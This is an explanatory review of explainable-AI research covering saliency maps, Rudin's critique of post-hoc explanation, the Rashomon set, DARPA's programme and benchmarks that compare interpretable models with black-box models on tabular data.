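Fewer than a quarter of these methods explain deep networks, and almost as many explain tree ensembles. But the methods for deep networks all date from 2015 or later, whereas the latest one for shallow networks dates from 2012. All seven methods designed only for images or only for text explain deep networks. The survey lists only the references judged to be the main ones, so these proportions are a rough guide to the field.

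Researchers were explaining neural networks long before deep learning. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that propose ways to turn networks into rules, as Thrun did with his robot arm. The first method dates from 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. The number of papers then fell, possibly because interest in neural networks also fell, but it has risen again in recent years.

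For the years since 2023, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 XAI papers from three large machine learning conferences. On average, only 16% of the papers mainly studied models other than neural networks. A smaller check of papers from two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language, found none at all. These are the shares for each of the main conferences, in order of date:

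| Conference | Models other than neural networks | Vision applications | Language applications | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 29% | 45% | 11% | 8% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 20% | 58% | 23% | 18% |
| ICLR 2024 | 8% | 38% | 32% | 20% |
| ICML 2024 | 12% | 47% | 32% | 17% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 21% | 44% | 23% | 23% |
| ICLR 2025 | 9% | 44% | 34% | 30% |

The figures are approximate. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. The shares for ICML 2023 seem to come from only 38 papers.

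Mechanistic interpretability explains only part of the imbalance. It is arguably a separate field from XAI, because its results don't have to help anyone who uses the network. Leaving out papers on mechanistic interpretability would raise the average share of work on other models from 16% to only about 20%, assuming those papers were all about neural networks.

A preference for post-hoc explanation doesn't fully explain the focus on neural networks either. About half of the papers claimed to be mainly about models interpretable by construction. Since only 16% were about models other than neural networks, at least a third of all the papers must have been about networks designed to be interpretable, perhaps like the bird classifiers with prototypes or named concepts.

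These conferences publish only a small part of the literature. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 XAI papers and preprints spanning about a decade. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports 7,767 publications that mention both "machine learning" and "interpretability". Neither count is broken down by model type, so it is unclear how many of the papers explain, for example, a boosted-tree model of hospital records.

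Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. Of these, 71% had used feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, as TreeSHAP does. Only 12% had used mechanistic interpretability. Since boosted trees do well on tabular data, much applied work probably involves explaining them, but the survey results don't show which models the respondents were explaining.

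### Tasks without a readable rival

Explainable AI has probably concentrated on deep networks partly because they were much better than other models at certain tasks. After a deep network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, deep networks became the standard choice for images, speech and text. A lender who doesn't want to use a random forest can switch to a scoring system, but someone who needs to recognise faces or translate letters has had no comparable alternative.

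The 2018 survey attributes this to the form of the data. People find pictures and sentences easy to understand, but a program must convert them into long lists of numbers, which people find hard to interpret. For example, a rule for recognising a cat might require pixel 5,000 to be dark. If the cat moves slightly to the left, pixel 5,000 shows the carpet and the rule fails. A list of rules that covered every position, size and colour of cat would be far too long to read.

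This can't be the only cause, because deep networks also came to dominate speech recognition, yet fewer than 1% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted demonstrate applications in speech or audio. Speech researchers may publish elsewhere. Another possible reason is that people can see at a glance whether a highlighted part of a photograph makes sense, whereas a highlighted tenth of a second of sound is harder to judge.

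### Saliency maps

Neural networks are also convenient to explain because they are differentiable, which means calculus can give the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. These rates are called gradients, and anyone with white-box access, like the auditor in the earlier example, can get all of them in a single pass. A saliency map is a picture that shows how much each pixel of the input image matters to the output. In the simplest kind, the pixels with the largest gradients are the brightest.

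Take an image with three pixels and a network whose score for "cat" is

s = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) + 0.1x₃

If the pixels have values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, then 2x₁ − x₂ is 1.1, which is positive. Raising x₁ by 0.01 therefore raises the score by 0.02, raising x₂ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01, and raising x₃ by 0.01 raises it by 0.001. Dividing each change in the score by 0.01 and dropping the sign gives brightnesses of 2, 1 and 0.1 for the three pixels in the map.

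This doesn't work on a decision tree. If a tree splits on whether a flat is larger than 60 square metres, slightly enlarging a 70-square-metre flat doesn't change the prediction. The gradient is 0 for every flat that isn't exactly at a threshold. This difference can explain why researchers developed so many methods specifically for networks, but not why they paid less attention to tree ensembles, which have their own fast method, TreeSHAP.

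Gradients can also mislead on networks. Suppose a score rises with two pixels only until their sum reaches 1:

s = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

When both pixels are 1, the score is 1 and slight changes to the pixels don't affect it, so the map is blank. Yet turning both pixels to 0 would reduce the score to 0. Integrated gradients, one of the ten methods for deep networks in the 2018 survey, avoids this problem by averaging the gradients over a series of images from black to the real one. Here each pixel's gradient is 1 for the first half of the series and 0 for the second. Each pixel therefore gets 0.5, and the two add up to the score of 1.

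Even an accurate saliency map doesn't show what the network does with the highlighted pixels. Rudin gives the example of a picture whose map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". She says that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, which makes them similar for every class. Maps can also look alike because they ignore the signs of the gradients. If brightening a pixel raises the husky score and lowers the flute score by the same amount, the pixel is equally bright on both maps.

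Rudin also objects that researchers often show only the map for the correct label. That map could highlight the outline of a dog even if the network were always wrong, so readers may mistakenly conclude that the network has recognised the dog.

Saliency maps are more useful for detecting when a network relies on the wrong part of an image. The 2018 survey describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies solely by the snow in the background. A map that highlights the snow and leaves the animal dark reveals this problem. Rudin accepts that maps can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores.

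Researchers test in several ways whether a map is faithful to the network. In one test, they replace the trained weights with random ones. If the map barely changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. In another, they alter parts of the image and check whether the prediction changes as the map suggests. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a method can pass one test and fail another. They add that a faithful map may still be of little use, for example if it highlights a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found but doesn't help with the diagnosis.

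### DARPA, European law and language models

DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, formulated an explainable AI programme in 2015 and funded research under it from 2017 to 2021. TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) dates the launch to 2016 and describes the aim as solving one of the main problems of deep learning and neural networks.

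The programme's own documents describe a broader aim. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, by Gunning and Aha, says that the programme sought to create AI systems whose models and decisions end users could understand and "appropriately" trust, which presumably includes distrusting them when they are likely to be wrong. This required more explainable models, good ways of presenting explanations, and research into the psychology of explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from November 2017 that shares its title with the 2019 survey, lists questions a user might ask a system, such as "Why not something else?" and "When do you fail?". The slides describe machine learning models in general, not just deep networks, as opaque.

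The programme can't have started the shift towards deep networks, because several of the methods in the 2018 survey were published in 2016 or earlier, before the funded research began. It probably strengthened the shift, but how much is hard to tell.

European data protection law created some demand for explanations. The 2018 survey warned that the GDPR's right to an explanation would remain a "dead letter" without technology to explain black boxes. However, the law covers automated decisions about people regardless of the kind of model, and lenders and insurers typically make such decisions from tabular data. If the law had been the main cause, researchers should have studied tree ensembles and scoring formulas more.

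Few practitioners gave the law as their reason, either. Only 3 of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed mentioned compliance with regulations as a goal, while 20 wanted to understand patterns in data. About 70% of the respondents worked at universities, though, so a survey of banks might well have a different result.

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of models that combine several kinds of data, suggests that the spread of AI agents based on language models may also have increased interest in explanations. The conference figures are consistent with this. The share of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose between consecutive editions of each conference, from 8% to 17% at ICML, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. The share with applications in language tripled at ICML but changed little at the other two. Language models can't have caused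 the original concentration on networks, but they have probably helped to maintain it.

### The accuracy trade-off

DARPA's call for research proposals charted learning methods by accuracy and explainability, placing them along a smooth curve on which more of one meant less of the other. Breiman had drawn a similar contrast between accuracy and simplicity. If the chart is right, it makes sense to keep the black box and explain it, because replacing it with a readable model would reduce accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* still presents much the same trade-off, contrasting simple models that capture relatively simple relations with neural networks that solve complex problems but are hard to understand.

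Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data. Its axes have no numbers, and it isn't clear which algorithms would reproduce it. She doubts it is fair to compare a decision tree program from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. When the features are meaningful, she says, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones.

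She also criticises the assumption that analysts train their models on a fixed dataset. She had worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, manhole inspections and records of cables dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results led the team to correct errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were sparse ones with meaningful features.

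Suppose the records use 0 for an unknown installation year. An analyst who reads the model notices that it treats some cables as 2,000 years old, and corrects the records. This might raise the model's accuracy from 80% to 84%, while a black box trained on the uncorrected records might reach only 81%. But a black box trained on the corrected records might reach 85%. Rudin's experience is good evidence that readable models help analysts improve their data, but weaker evidence that a readable model will be the most accurate one once the data are clean.

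### The Rashomon set

Rudin's more general argument is about how many accurate models a dataset allows. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given class that is almost as accurate as the best one:

R(ε) = all models f in F with error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε

F is the class of models, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε (epsilon) is the extra error the analyst will accept. If the best model has an error of 20% and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F with an error up to 21%. The name comes from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Breiman had already used the name for the existence of many equally good models.

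Rudin argues that if a dataset allows a large set of accurate models, that set often contains at least one that people can understand. So an interpretable model about as accurate as the best black box may well exist, even if nobody has found one yet.

Randomness in the outcome tends to make the set larger. Suppose a model predicts whether 1,000 borrowers will repay their loans, and even the best model is wrong about 200 of them because repayment partly depends on later events, such as illness. A model that is wrong about 210 also belongs to the set. It may disagree with the best model about far more than ten borrowers, because reversing the predictions for borderline cases corrects almost as many mistakes as it creates. A difference of one percentage point is also hard to measure, since an error rate of 20% on 1,000 cases has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points from chance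 alone.

Even a large set of models may not contain a short one. In the odd-or-even problem with ten inputs, if every combination is equally common, any leaf of a decision tree that doesn't check all ten inputs is wrong half the time. A tree with an error of at most 1% can send no more than 2% of cases to such leaves. Raising ε to one percentage point therefore barely shrinks the tree, which still needs more than 1,000 leaves, compared with 1,024 for a tree that makes no errors.

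The Rashomon argument is therefore a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. CORELS produced a readable model with three rules for predicting re-arrest in Florida, but nobody has found a readable model for language that performs as well as the networks in common use.

### Benchmarks on tables

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. The remaining difference can still be noticeable. If always predicting the most common answer is wrong 30% of the time and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model that achieves 90% of this improvement is wrong 12% of the time, a fifth more often than the complex one. *General Pitfalls* recommends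 starting with linear models or trees, then trying additive models, and measuring how much accuracy each step adds.

Some recent benchmarks compare boosted trees with neural networks on tables. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo scores, as in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. These scores are for methods that its authors tuned and then combined in several versions:

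| Method | Kind | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 |
| TabM | Neural network | 1552 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1489 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1446 |

*Position* (2026), a paper about claims of state-of-the-art performance, reports that the benchmark covers 51 datasets and that a method shows its full potential only when several versions of it are combined. RealMLP's 37-point lead over LightGBM corresponds to winning about 55% of their comparisons, and the two scores' margins of error overlap. RealMLP also took about 16 times as long to train.

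*TabAbax* (2026) gives newer results for the same 51 datasets and 99 methods. Models that their developers train in advance, like TabPFN, had moved to the top. One of them, Kumo-Tabular, won 94.6% of its comparisons. The win rate doesn't measure how much more accurate it was, because a model with an error of 10.0% on every dataset would always beat one with an error of 10.1%. *TabArena* also measures the size of the gap. The best method on each dataset had an error that was on average 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and 6.4% lower than RealMLP's. That is fairly small, since an 8.3% reduction lowers an error of 10% to about 9.2%.

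All of these methods are black boxes, so the scores don't show how much accuracy an additive model would lose. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax".

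The trade-off is clear for images, speech and language, where no readable model is competitive. For tabular data, it depends on the dataset. In Breiman's tests, replacing a single tree with a forest improved letter recognition far more than diabetes prediction. The difference is probably small when the features are meaningful, few of them interact and the outcome depends partly on chance. It can be large when complicated combinations of features almost determine the outcome and there is enough data to learn them.

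### Whether to explain black boxes at all

Rudin thinks that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice in high-stakes decisions. Many researchers don't try to build an interpretable model because they believe it would be less accurate. Universities train them in deep learning rather than interpretable modeling, and common software offers little support for interpretable models. Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, although she had worked on many in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

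She also thinks that adding an explanation creates new problems. If something goes wrong, people have to look for errors in two models instead of one. An explanation may also omit what a professional needs to combine the prediction with other information, as judges must combine a COMPAS score with the current charge. Rudin would prefer to call most explanations "summaries of predictions".

She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

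One defence of this focus is that no interpretable model performs as well as deep neural networks on language and vision. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but accept that language models have no known form that is interpretable by design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. This is compatible with Rudin's rule, which applies only when an interpretable model performs equally well. The rule would allow a hospital to use a language model to summarise patients' records, even though the stakes are high, but people would still need some way to examine the model.

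Another reply is that people have to examine models already in use. The 2018 survey describes a program that a London medical school used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. Its inputs did not mention ethnicity, but the program inferred ethnicity and sex from details such as surnames and places of birth, and gave women and ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview. A fairer program might have protected later applicants, but only investigating the old program could show how it had treated earlier applicants. The 2025 EU ruling on credit scores also requires companies to explain decisions their existing models have made.

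Neither side has much evidence about whether explanations help the people who receive them. Suh and colleagues found that only 128 of their 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, tested explanations on people. They searched only titles and abstracts for signs of such tests, so they probably missed many. Of the conference papers, 11% claimed to include a user study. Some of the studies that Suh and colleagues found were weak because they involved only two or three experts or compared an explanation with an obviously worse one.

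In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of the 34 users of post-hoc methods said the explanations had helped significantly, as did 7 of another 9 people who used only interpretable models. These groups are too small, and their tasks probably too different, for a fair comparison. Nearly a quarter of the 34 had not checked whether their explanations were correct.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to prioritize defining what an explanation is for, who will use it, and what result would prove it wrong. At present, 77% of the papers propose a new method and only 11% formally define their goal. They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. They reply that its researchers could see from benchmark scores whether a new method predicted better, whereas researchers who develop explanations have no comparable measure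 of progress.
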